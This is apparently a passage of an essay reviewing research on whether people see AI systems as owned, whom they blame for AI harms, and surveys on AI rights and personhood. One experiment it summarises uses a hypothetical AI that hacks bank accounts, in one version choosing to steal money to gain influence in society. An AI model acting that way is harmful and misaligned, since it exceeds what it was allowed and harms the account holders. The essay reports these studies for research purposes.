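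Corion is closer to a chatbot than the 2016 robots were, and researchers could easily add a question about ownership to the Corion experiment. They would first have to change the part of the story that follows the description of Corion's abilities, in which its boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop. People don't think that bosses own their employees, so presenting Corion as an employee would suggest to participants that its boss doesn't own it.

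## Experiments on harm, blame and the creator's rights

The finding that autonomy makes a robot seem less owned matters for retraining and deletion only if people think that owning a thing entitles someone to change or destroy it. They do seem to think this about ordinary objects. The evidence comes from *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (2024), which reports four experiments about objects that may or may not have passed from one person to another.

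In the first experiment, 120 American adults judged ownership in a series of simple events that differed in small, planned ways. They agreed about some events and disagreed sharply about others. Another 120 adults overestimated how much people agreed. The researchers then asked 130 people what it was acceptable to do with the object. Differences in people's views on ownership predicted their views on using, altering, controlling and destroying it. The same pattern appeared among another 130 people in an experiment that didn't explicitly mention ownership, so the connection doesn't depend on prompting people with the word "owner".

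The disagreements seem to come from at least two intuitive theories of ownership. Some people give most weight to what the parties intended, and others to who physically has the object. *People Have Systematically Different Intuitions about Ownership even in Seemingly Simple Cases* (Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), an earlier abstract from the same project, describes these theories as stable, so the same person tends to reason the same way from one event to the next. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at a friend's house and the friend keeps it for years. Someone who cares about intentions will probably say the man still owns it, because he never meant to give it away, while someone who cares about possession may think it now belongs to the friend.

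People could disagree in the same way about the weights of an AI model. If a stranger downloads a leaked copy, he has it on his own computer, but the developer never intended to part with it. People who put possession first might accept that he can alter or delete his copy, while people who put intentions first might think he has no right to touch it. Each group would probably overestimate how many people agree with it.

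These experiments show that judgements about ownership and permission are correlated, but not that one causes the other. They also used passive objects, such as an umbrella, whereas an AI agent can arguably do something terrible or heroic that makes people reconsider who owns it.

### An invention that drowns a dog

Stonehouse and Friedman (2026) studied whether a created being's behaviour affects who people think owns it. They ran seven preregistered experiments with 2,499 participants. The story they used was about a woman who invents a creature that either drowns a dog or saves one. Participants more often said she owned the creature when it drowned the dog.

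This is odd if ownership comes from making things. In *By me, for me*, a thesis on how people acquire ownership by creating objects, participants judged that someone who makes an object from materials nobody owns becomes its owner, but not if the attempt to make it fails. The inventor succeeds in making her creature whether it drowns the dog or saves it, so her claim as its maker should be equally strong in both versions.

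Participants saw the creature as more hers when it was harmful. One could expect the opposite, because if she wanted to build a gentle companion and got something that drowns dogs, she has arguably failed to make what she intended.

Two of the ideas about the disobedient appointment agent predict this result. People may use ownership to identify who is responsible for harm, or they may care less about a creature that kills a pet and so find it easier to call it property. The basic result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

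### Owners who did nothing wrong

The link between ownership and responsibility for harm is very old. Under the Laws of Eshnunna, a legal code from ancient Mesopotamia, if one ox gored another to death, the two owners divided the price of the living ox and the carcass of the dead one. Psychological theories of ownership have mostly dealt with owners' rights and paid little attention to their responsibility for harm.

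In *Children Hold Owners Responsible When Property Causes Harm*, Bowman-Smith, Goulding and Friedman tested whether the link between ownership and responsibility for harm is a basic part of how people think about ownership or something they learn from the law. Their experiments involved 572 children aged three to seven, who are unlikely to know any legal cases.

In one experiment, 60 children aged four to six heard about two girls who each owned a wagon. The wind blew one wagon into a plant and knocked the plant over. Most children said that the wagon's owner should apologise, and most said that the other girl shouldn't. The four-year-olds answered the same way as the six-year-olds.

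The researchers asked a separate group of 60 children whether each girl had let the wagon knock over the plant. The children were split on whether the owner had, and most said the other girl had not. Children were more likely to say that the owner should apologise than that she had let the accident happen. Bowman-Smith and colleagues point out that this comparison is between separate groups, but it suggests that many children hold an owner responsible without thinking she was careless.

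Children's views on who should repair the damage were less consistent. In the simple story about the plant, six-year-olds mostly said the owner should fix it, while younger children chose between the girls roughly at random. When 200 children heard a more complicated version, in which the wagon hit a tree and a birdhouse fell down near the other girl, no age group mostly chose the owner. Bowman-Smith and colleagues suggest that young children know little about who should repair things because adults usually repair things for them.

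Bowman-Smith and colleagues also compared harm caused by property with harm caused by people. Children were as likely to say that a pet owner should apologise for her pet's noise as for her own. The researchers explain this by proposing that people see property as an extension of its owner, who therefore has responsibilities for it as well as rights over it.

The children started with an owner and worked out who was responsible. The participants who read about the drowned dog may have done the reverse, deciding that the inventor was responsible and inferring that she owned the creature. That would be a natural mistake if ownership and responsibility normally go together, though the experiments with children don't show that anyone makes it.

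### An inventor who meant well

In Stonehouse and Friedman's fifth experiment, when the inventor meant well, participants were just as inclined to say that she owned a creature that did harm as one that did good.

This result is hard to explain if people simply assign every harmful thing to an owner who can answer for it. Children thought the girl with the wagon should apologise even though she hadn't meant any harm. By that reasoning, an inventor with good intentions should be just as answerable for her creature, so the dog's drowning should still have made the creature seem more hers.

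The result also counts against the idea that people stop caring about a creature that kills. The dog drowns and the creature behaves just as badly whether or not the woman who invented it meant well. If participants' feelings about the creature explained the effect, her intentions shouldn't have mattered.

The most plausible explanation is that participants were judging the inventor. They tied the creature more closely to her when they could see her as a bad person who had caused a bad result, but when she meant well, the harm looked like bad luck. This would fit an argument that Blazsek and Heintz (2025) discuss, that people judge ownership partly by working out what is in other people's minds and not only by following rules. The explanation is tentative because it depends on an effect that researchers looked for and didn't find.

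If the same is true of AI companies, people's view of a company's motives could affect how firmly they say that a harmful system belongs to it. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot after careful testing and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. People might see this as an accident and not change their view of who owns the chatbot. If the company had known about the problem and released the chatbot anyway, people would be more likely to blame the company by saying that the chatbot is its product.

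### More owned, with fewer rights

In the seventh experiment, participants judged both whether the inventor owned her creature and what rights she had over it. They granted her more rights over the helpful creature, although they judged it to be less owned.

The same change in the story made participants more willing to say that the inventor owned the creature but less willing to let her exercise an owner's rights. The 2024 study would suggest the opposite, because participants in that study who saw someone as an object's owner also thought that person could alter or destroy it.

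The difference may arise because the 2024 study always involved two people with competing claims. If the umbrella doesn't belong to the friend, it belongs to the other man, and he has the right to throw it away. Taking rights away from the inventor doesn't give them to a rival. Participants could think that she owns the creature but shouldn't control it, and that nobody else owns it.

People may also use "owns" to mean two things: having the benefits on Honoré's list and bearing the burdens. The same person usually has both, so people don't need to separate them. When a creature drowns a dog, people have a reason to assign its inventor more of the burdens and fewer of the benefits. On this reading, participants who said that she owned the harmful creature meant mainly that she was responsible for it.

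Something similar happens with dangerous pets. If a man trains his dog to attack people and it mauls a neighbour, the neighbour sends him the medical bills because the dog is clearly his. But many people would also think he shouldn't be allowed to keep the dog, breed from it or sell it to a friend. Someone with a gentle dog can do far more with it, even though he owns his dog just as much as she owns hers.

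A simpler explanation is that people trust a creator whose invention has turned out well, so they may let her decide what happens to it. This explains why participants gave her more rights over the helpful creature, but not why they thought she owned it less. Perhaps they partly credited the creature for saving a dog, and so saw it more as a being in its own right.

Whatever the explanation, asking people only whether a company owns its AI system is a poor way to learn what they would let the company do. In the 2016 experiments, too, autonomy made people less inclined to see the being as owned, but they found it no less acceptable to pay for it and keep it. In the inventor's case, judgments about ownership and rights even moved in opposite directions.

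A right to destroy something lets its holder choose whether to do it. Someone who thinks the inventor has lost that right may still believe that she has a duty to destroy the creature, or that the police should do it for her. So even if people deny the inventor this right, it doesn't follow that they would stop a developer from shutting down a harmful AI system. A person could say that a company owns a dangerous model, must switch it off, and has no right to keep selling it. Questions about rights would miss the belief that the company must switch it off.

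### Robots and ordinary outcomes

Stonehouse and Friedman tested four types of creature, but in supplementary studies they found no such effect for robots alone. This is the most important limit on applying the results to AI, because robots are closer to AI systems than living creatures are.

Autonomy changed people's judgements about robots in 2016, so this result is probably not due to a fixed belief that robots always have owners. People may instead see a robot that drowns a dog as broken. They would learn less about its inventor's character from a malfunction than from a vicious animal, so they would have less reason to tie the robot to her. The effect could also exist for robots but be too small for the supplementary studies to detect. For now, it isn't safe to assume that an AI system's bad behaviour makes people more likely to say that its developer owns it.

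None of the experiments included a neutral outcome, in which the creature neither harmed nor helped the dog, so they cannot show whether harm makes a creature seem more owned, helping makes it seem less owned, or both. Most of what AI systems do is unremarkable, such as summarising a report or fixing a spreadsheet. Against that background, public opinion about who owns them would shift after accidents if only harm matters. If only helping matters, accidents would make no difference, but a system that made a medical discovery or talked someone out of suicide might seem less like property.

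### Blaming the robot

Experiments on blame deal with machines more directly, though they don't cover ownership. They are useful here mainly for showing whether people who see a machine as autonomous place less blame on the humans around it.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave people short descriptions of accidents and changed only what they called the machine. In one story, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod impales her shoulder. Half of the readers were told that the machine moving the rod was an "autonomous fabrication robot", and the other half that it was a "fabrication machine". The researchers wrote 24 stories in settings such as hospitals, factories and the military, and each of the 145 participants read eight.

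Participants rated the robots slightly higher than the machines on agency (by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale) and blamed them more (by 0.29 points). They blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both cases. A second experiment with 143 people found similar differences in agency and blame. Participants also thought that both the robots and the machines had almost no feelings.

The differences are small, but they came from changing only two words. Every robot is a machine, so the two descriptions could easily have referred to the same equipment. Dawtry and Callan think the phrase "autonomous robot" may work like a stereotype, leading people to assume some human-like abilities without further evidence. A company that advertises its product as an autonomous agent may therefore be encouraging people to blame the product. Because both words changed at once, it isn't clear how much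 of the effect comes from "autonomous" and how much from "robot".

The higher agency ratings accounted for about half of the extra blame in both experiments. This fits the idea that people blame a robot because they think it could have acted differently. People may instead blame the robot first and then credit it with agency to justify the blame. Dawtry and Callan didn't test that possibility, but they consider it unlikely because earlier research shows that beliefs about someone's state of mind affect blame.

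Their third experiment provides better evidence, because it changed the robot's abilities directly. The researchers told 282 participants about an armed robot with either advanced or basic abilities. The advanced version had better sensors, navigation and target tracking, and it needed less human oversight. During a raid to catch a terrorist, the robot fired its machine gun in circumstances that weren't fully clear, and a girl later died of her wounds. The participants then rated how much blame each party deserved, from 1 to 7:

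| Party | Basic robot | Advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| The commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| The technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the advanced robot more, but they did not place significantly less blame on the officer who ordered its use or the operator who deployed it. Even the advanced robot's blame rating was well below theirs. People seem to have added some blame for the robot without taking any away from the humans.

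This counts against a common worry about autonomous weapons, that the people behind them will escape responsibility because the weapon "decided". But Dawtry and Callan asked only about the people who used or supervised the robots, not the companies that built them. They cite research on driverless cars in which automation lowered blame for the person in the driving seat and raised it for the manufacturer. The effect of autonomy on human blame may therefore depend on whether researchers ask about the people who use a system or those who make it.

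### Who chose the method?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied a harm that a present-day AI agent could plausibly cause. In the scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome, deserved blame for it and could foresee it.

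In the first study, a user asked an AI for something harmless and the AI chose an illegal way to do it. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. Participants' own explanations most often mentioned intention and foresight (26%), autonomy (20%) and the breaking of norms (18%).

A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked only for money, as before. In the third, no one asked for money, but the AI worked out that money would increase its influence in society and decided to steal some.

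| Who chose the goal | Who chose the method | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 87 | 47 |
| User | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | 49 | 73 |

Letting the AI choose its method made a large difference, but letting it choose its goal as well added almost nothing. This is surprising, because an AI that seeks power for itself sounds far more independent than one that takes a bad shortcut. Participants may have thought that deciding to rob a bank was enough for the AI to deserve the blame, whatever its reason.

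This may help show which part of autonomy matters to people, a question the 2016 ownership experiments left open. Choosing how to carry out an instruction seems to be enough for blame, and many AI agents already do this. Ownership could depend on something else. For example, a lorry driver who chooses to drive down a pavement is to blame for it, but her freedom to choose a route isn't the reason nobody owns her.

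The second study also found that participants still blamed the user a fair amount when the AI acted on its own initiative. The user's rating of 49 is high for someone who didn't ask for a crime or even for money. Participants apparently didn't divide a fixed amount of blame between the user and the AI, since the two ratings added up to well over 100 in every version.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to rob a bank, participants gave the human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. They gave the AI that asked for the money about 26, compared with 50 for a human who had made the same request. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blame an AI less than a person for the same act because they see it as less autonomous.

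### The developer's share

The fourth study, with about 160 participants, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer hadn't run the tests that could have revealed the danger.

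Participants rated the developer around 80 for both causing the harm and deserving blame, whether it had ignored a warning or failed to look for one. They thought the developer could foresee the harm better than anyone else when it had seen the test results. The high ratings are surprising because people usually see the party closest to an outcome as its main cause, and the developer was far from the hacked accounts.

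When participants could also blame a developer, they saw the user as less of a cause than participants in the earlier study had, especially if the user had asked only for money. They held the AI about as responsible as the earlier participants had. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects how people judge the other humans but leaves their view of the AI mostly unchanged.

Participants readily accepted that the AI had chosen to rob a bank, but they also held the developer responsible. A developer therefore can't expect to escape blame by arguing that its system acted by itself. If people come to see an AI agent as less of a possession because it makes its own decisions, they may still hold its maker responsible for what it does. Similarly, people can expect parents to pay for a window their teenage son has broken without thinking that they own him.

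In both versions the developer had done something wrong, and people might be more lenient towards one that had tested its system thoroughly and found no problems. Stonehouse and Friedman's fifth experiment suggests this, because an inventor's good intentions removed the effect of harm on judgements of ownership. A version of the bank story with a careful developer would show whether good intentions also reduce blame, and adding the question "who owns this AI?" would connect the research on blame with the research on ownership.

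Other studies differ on how people divide blame between humans and AI. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments on driverless cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, a healthcare study in which they judged the two about equally, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same decision. They also cite Joo (2024), who found that people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Dawtry and Callan found no such loss of human responsibility. The setting and the human's job probably both matter, since a manager who is supposed to keep workers safe has failed to do so whether or not the robot has a mind.

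### An AI made of parts

People's judgements also depend on whether they think of an AI as a single system. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79 and the language model 70. The user's rating was 28, compared with 50 in the study where the AI was a single system.

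The user did the same thing in both studies. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over more parties when the description included more, although the rating scales didn't require them to. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made little difference, and participants still blamed the user most.

Real AI agents often have parts that belong to different companies. One company may hold the language model's weights while another sells the software that lets the model make payments. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the part that moved the money more than the part that planned the theft. The public might therefore blame the payment software's maker, even if only the model's developer could have retrained the model to refuse.

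## Surveys on whether AI is a tool or a holder of rights

Experiments can show what changes people's judgements about AI, but estimating how many people in a country hold a particular view requires an opinion survey with a good sample. Pollsters have mostly asked whether AI systems should have rights and hardly ever whether anyone owns them, so the results are only indirect evidence of views on ownership.

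In June 2026, 11% of American registered voters said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, whereas 38% of American adults had supported legal rights for sentient AI three years earlier. Support may have fallen in between, but the two groups answered very different questions.

### A tool or a legal person

The firm Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 people for the news site The Center Square between June 1 and June 4, 2026. The sample included 915 Republicans, 1,013 Democrats and 297 independents who lean towards neither party. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters thought people should always treat AI as "a tool controlled by humans, not an entity to confer legal rights", 11% thought it should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure. The Center Square paraphrases the question,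 so voters may have seen slightly different wording.

Support for rights or personhood barely varied by political party, at 11% among both Democrats and Republicans and 12% among independents. It was higher among people aged 18 to 29, at 21%, and among Black respondents, at 24%, though 62% of Black respondents said AI is a tool. Young Americans are less likely to register to vote, so a poll of all adults might have found slightly more support for rights.

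The main difficulty is that each answer combines several opinions. Suppose a woman thinks it should be illegal to torment a robot that feels pain, but also wants people to be able to switch the robot off. Neither "tool" nor "holder of rights" fits her view. If control matters more to her, she will probably choose "tool", and the poll will count her among those who reject legal rights for AI.

Mike Noble, who founded the polling firm, thought the result was about control, saying "we need to have control on this". He also said that AI isn't "quite there yet" and won't be for a long time. That is a reason to refuse rights to today's systems, but the question was about what should always be the case. Some voters may have reasoned as he did and chosen "always" even though they only meant for now.

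The phrase "controlled by humans" also doesn't specify which humans, so the 77% is not evidence of support for letting developers do what they like with their own systems. The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* reports that 45% of voters in the same poll said there was too little government regulation of AI and 13% said there was too much. Someone who wants officials to supervise AI companies closely could readily agree that AI is a tool under human control.

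### Surveys about sentient AI

The 38% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the research group Sentience Institute has run since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, which questioned 1,232 American adults. The polling company Ipsos recruited them, and the researchers balanced the sample to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

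The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs," with an option for no opinion. It defined sentience in terms of experiences such as happiness and suffering. In 2021, 37% agreed, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sentience Institute surveyed another 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, and 38% agreed.

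Support depended heavily on the kind of protection proposed. In 2021, 59% backed welfare standards for sentient AI, while 37% backed legal rights. About 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% thought they deserve to be in the moral circle. Welfare standards are also legal protections if a government enforces them, so the word "rights" may have put some people off more than the idea of protecting a machine did.

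In the same survey, 80% agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." This item didn't specify that the AIs were sentient, so it doesn't directly contradict the support for rights. All these percentages exclude people with no opinion, roughly 15% of respondents on a typical item. Even allowing for them, about three in ten of all respondents must have agreed both that sentient AIs deserve respect and that AIs should be subservient.

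People who felt more threatened by AI were also more likely to endorse AI subservience. Pauketat and colleagues suggest fear as one possible reason, though a correlation can't establish that. If fear is a reason, some people want control over AI mainly because they think it is dangerous, and we could learn little from their answers about whether they regard it as property.

### What AIMS covers and leaves out

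Several AIMS items concern acts similar to those an owner has the right to do. Respondents judged whether it is wrong to physically damage or reprogram sentient AIs without their consent. Other items were proposals for worldwide bans on making sentient AIs work, or using them in medical experiments, without their consent. Another item was "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to."

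None of these items is about whether a particular company owns a particular system. The item on using artificial beings is about a right held by humans in general, whereas an owner can stop others from using her property. No item covers switching off or deleting an AI. Someone who thinks reprogramming a sentient AI is wrong might think deletion is worse, because it ends the AI's existence, or might prefer deletion to leaving the AI with an altered personality.

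Pauketat and colleagues found more support for safeguards in research on sentient AI than for the view that reprogramming it without consent is wrong. Respondents were also more willing to ban the development of AI sentience than to ban making sentient AIs work without consent. This could mean that people would rather avoid creating sentient AIs than give up using them once they exist.

The word "consent" makes these results hard to interpret, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge, because people may not think the idea applies to a machine. Someone who finds it absurd to ask a chatbot's permission will disagree that reprogramming it without consent is wrong, but might still object if a company reprogrammed a sentient chatbot to be miserable.

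Owning a robot or an AI device had no significant effect on how much moral consideration people gave sentient AI, but exposure to stories and information about AI predicted more consideration on five of the six measures. In 2021, people mostly owned devices like robotic vacuum cleaners, which give an owner little reason to wonder about sentience. Today's chatbots might affect their users more.

Sentience Institute plans to repeat its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* periodically, but the dataset it asks researchers to cite is from 2023. A newer wave with the same wording would be the best way to tell whether opinion has really hardened.

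### Rights and duties for a system that feels

A survey from May 2024 gives more detail on which rights people have in mind. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. They recruited the public through Prolific, an online research platform, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. To recruit the researchers, they emailed a random selection of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Only 6.2% of those emailed took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views on subjective experience.

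The survey used "subjective experience" to mean the capacity to take in the world from one's own viewpoint, for example by perceiving things or by feeling pleasure or pain. It asked respondents to assume they were confident that an AI system had this ability, then rate how much they agreed that the system should have various protections, rights and duties. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered these items. The table combines those who agreed somewhat and strongly.

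| The system should ... | Public agreeing | AI researchers agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Be accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 48% |
| Have "computing rights" | 49% | 35% |
| Receive the same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
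| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Have autonomy to act freely, not under others' control | 33% | 29% |

Both groups were much more willing to give the system duties than rights. They were least willing to give it freedom from control. Even assuming that the system could feel, 51% of the public and 57% of the researchers disagreed with the item on autonomy.

At least 44% of the public must have wanted the system to be accountable for its actions without agreeing that it should be free from others' control. This combination is odd by the standards of the 2016 ownership experiments, which treated responsibility as part of autonomy. The survey didn't specify what form accountability would take, so respondents may have been thinking of something like a soldier, who follows orders but answers for a crime. Or they may have taken "accountable" to mean that someone would correct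 the system or switch it off if it misbehaved.

Fear probably explains some of the reluctance too. In the public sample, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, while 14% disagreed. Evidence that a system has feelings could therefore lead people to treat it more kindly but also to want to restrain it more.

"Computing rights" are the rights most closely related to shutdown. Dreksler and colleagues gave respondents three examples: updates and maintenance, access to energy, and self-development. A right to energy could count against switching a system off, but a respondent may have meant only that a system should have enough electricity while it is in use.

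A right to updates is harder still to apply. Developers would call retraining a model an update, but it could either honour the model's right to maintenance or violate its right to develop in its own way. These results don't justify concluding that 49% of Americans oppose shutting down or retraining a sentient AI. At least one in six respondents from the public accepted computing rights without agreeing to autonomy. They may think of a sentient AI as something that needs looking after but doesn't make all its own decisions, much like a patient or a pet.

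Computing rights were also where the two groups disagreed most clearly about what to grant the system. The difference was only just statistically significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. AI researchers may see energy and updates as ordinary engineering decisions, and so find it strange to call them rights, but the survey didn't test this.

### Earlier surveys

Dreksler and colleagues note that the preference for duties and basic protections over political rights matches the findings of several earlier studies, including those by de Graaf and colleagues and by Lima and colleagues.

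In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 internet users for their first impressions of 11 rights that future autonomous machines might have. Participants opposed most of them but favoured a right against cruel treatment. A smaller, more representative sample of 164 Americans gave similar answers.

The researchers also tested how firm these impressions were by telling some participants about non-human entities that already have legal rights and correcting misconceptions for others. Both made people more favourable to rights for machines. A quick "no" therefore doesn't always express a settled conviction, since someone who thinks only humans have rights may answer differently after learning that companies have them.

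*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) reports a survey of 1,061 American adults about nine groups, including sentient AI, foreigners, corporations, animals, the environment and people who will live in the far future. About a third of respondents would grant legal personhood to sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group. They wanted less legal protection for sentient AI than for every other group except corporations.

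Liberals in that survey were more favourable to sentient AI than conservatives, but the Center Square poll found no comparable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The parties may have converged since 2021. It may also be that liberals are more willing to allow personhood in some cases, but most people in both parties prefer to treat AI as a tool when they have to choose.

### Why the answers differ

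Set side by side, the surveys are more consistent than they first appear.

| Survey | System described | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez and Winter, 2021 | Sentient AI | Whether to grant personhood, and in how many cases | About a third for personhood in at least some cases |
| AIMS, 2021 | Sentient AI | Degrees of agreement | 37% for legal rights |
| AIMS, 2023 | Sentient AI | Degrees of agreement | 38% for legal rights |
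| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | AI known to have subjective experience | Degrees of agreement | 36% for some civil and political rights |
| The Center Square, 2026 | Advanced AI | Choice between a tool and eventual rights | 11% for legal rights or personhood |

When researchers tell people that an AI can feel and let them answer on a scale of agreement, roughly a third support some kind of legal or political rights for it. Support was 11% in the 2026 survey of voters, the only survey that did neither. The way the surveys counted undecided people doesn't explain the gap, because excluding unsure voters would raise the 11% only to about 13%.

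The format of the question probably explains much of the difference. Of the 36% of the public who supported civil and political rights in 2024, two thirds agreed only somewhat. Only 12% of the sample agreed strongly, close to the 11% in the 2026 poll. Someone who mildly favours some rights for a machine that can feel may well choose "tool" when the alternative is legal personhood. The two figures could be close by coincidence, since the wording and the samples differed, but they would also be close if mostly committed supporters reject "tool" in a forced choice.

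Asking people whether they agree with a series of statements can have the opposite problem, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Pauketat and colleagues recognise that this may have affected AIMS. A survey entirely about sentient AI may also lead respondents to think that such AI is possible and that decent people care about it. That 80% agreed with subservience suggests that respondents didn't just give the answers that sounded kind, although a habit of agreeing would have raised that figure too.

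### Present systems and imagined ones

Assuming that an AI can feel is enough to make people much more supportive of protecting its welfare. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. 43% of the public agreed for AI systems with subjective experience, and 22% agreed for AI systems without it. Among AI researchers, the figures were 46% and 12%. The same people rated both kinds of system, which may have widened the gap by making the contrast obvious.

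In a second survey in 2023, Sentience Institute removed the word "sentient" from some AIMS items to see how people would respond without it. This survey also emphasised risk and safety more than the main one did, so either change could explain any difference in the answers.

In May 2024, the median member of the public put the chance that any existing AI system had subjective experience at 5%, and the median AI researcher put it at 1%. When asked how confident they would need to be before giving an AI system at least some moral consideration, the public gave a median answer of 67%, so a typical respondent was far from treating ChatGPT as something that matters for its own sake. AI has advanced considerably since then, so the 5% may be out of date.

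The same respondents expected this to change, giving a median estimate of a 60% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100. Someone who gave both typical answers would be close to granting moral consideration to some AI system within the lifetime of today's children, but could still call a present-day chatbot a tool.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak and colleagues asked 975 participants to rate 26 AI and non-AI entities. On average, participants rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants. They considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Ratings varied between AI systems, and participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

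People see so little agency in present AI systems that, on the autonomy theory of ownership, they have no reason to doubt that someone owns these systems. Self-driving cars might be an exception, but people are used to owning cars. The surveys of hypothetical AI don't test the theory either, because they specify that a system can feel but not that it makes its own decisions.

The distinction between imagined and present systems also depends on whether people can tell when an AI has started to feel. Survey respondents could assume that it had. Both the public and the AI researchers put the chance that people would be able to tell in real life at about 60%. Nearly half of the public (48%) thought a system's statements about its own experience would be very or extremely important evidence, compared with 34% of the researchers. Developers largely decide what their chatbots say about themselves,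 so developers could influence whether users apply their views about sentient AI to those chatbots.

### Neither a person nor someone's property

People who say in polls that AI is a tool and not a person don't necessarily think that someone may own it, since a thing can be neither a person nor property. For example, no American law makes a bear a legal person, and nobody owns a bear living wild in a forest. Under the traditional common-law rule, a wild animal becomes someone's property only when that person captures it. Starmans and Friedman's picture experiment showed that most adults' intuitions agree with this rule.

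Ownership and legal personhood can occur together or separately:

| | Someone owns it | Nobody owns it |
|---|---|---|
| A legal person | A company | An adult human |
| Not a legal person | A pet dog | A wild bear |

The 11% of voters who favoured rights or personhood for AI may still think a developer could own an AI system. A company can be a legal person and still belong to its shareholders, and these voters might imagine a similar arrangement for AI, with the system having its own legal standing and a parent firm in charge.

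People also own pets while caring a great deal about animals. In the 2024 survey, 91% of the public agreed that society should protect animals' welfare for their own sake. Of the protections that Dreksler and colleagues listed for an AI that can feel, care like that given to a pet was the most popular with the public, at 55%. Respondents may have been thinking only of kindness, but because pets have owners, they could support this kind of care without imagining an AI that nobody owns.

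However, AI that can feel doesn't fit the model of a pet very well. People wanted to hold it accountable for its actions, which they don't seriously do with dogs. They also cared much less about its welfare than about animals'. Public support for protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience was 43%, closer to the 49% for business corporations than to the 91% for both animals and the environment.

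Some of the 77% who chose "tool" in 2026 may want humans to control very powerful AI but not want a company to own it. A voter with that view would have to choose "tool", as would one who thinks developers may sell or delete their models whenever they want. Separate questions about who owns the system and who may delete it would distinguish these two voters.

### Electronic persons

The best-known proposal to give machines a legal status came from the European Parliament, which was concerned about liability for damage. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could then become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

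An electronic person would have been more like a company, which has legal personhood for practical reasons. Parliament's reasoning had little to do with whether robots can feel. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, since a robot would otherwise have nothing to pay with. Critics feared that manufacturers would use the robot's new status to escape their own liability.

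The proposal for electronic personhood only partly fits public opinion. Most people in the 2024 survey wanted an AI that could feel to be accountable for its actions, and the proposal would be one way to arrange that. But participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments kept blaming the developer even when the AI had chosen the crime. People who think this way would probably object if the robot's insurance paid and its maker owed nothing. In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, Parliament itself took a different view and said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

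Lima and colleagues designed their public opinion study in response to the 2017 proposal, and some of the misconceptions they corrected were about what the proposal would involve.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023, North Dakota changed the definition of "person" in its state code to exclude a similar list. Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, which forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

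The lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about rivers and lakes as about computers. Environmental campaigners in several countries have tried to win legal personhood for natural features, and a state that wants to prevent this can easily add AI to the same sentence. The laws are therefore weak evidence of how strongly people in those states feel about AI.

They agree with the majority in the 2026 poll, but they are stricter than public opinion about sentient AI. They make no exception for a system that can feel, though about a third of Americans in the earlier surveys would have wanted one.

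These laws don't make AI anyone's property. Utah's list of nonpersons includes the weather, which nobody owns. The laws also don't seem to prevent a state from protecting AI in other ways. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah all punish cruelty to animals while denying that animals are persons, and they could apparently ban tormenting a sentient robot in the same way.

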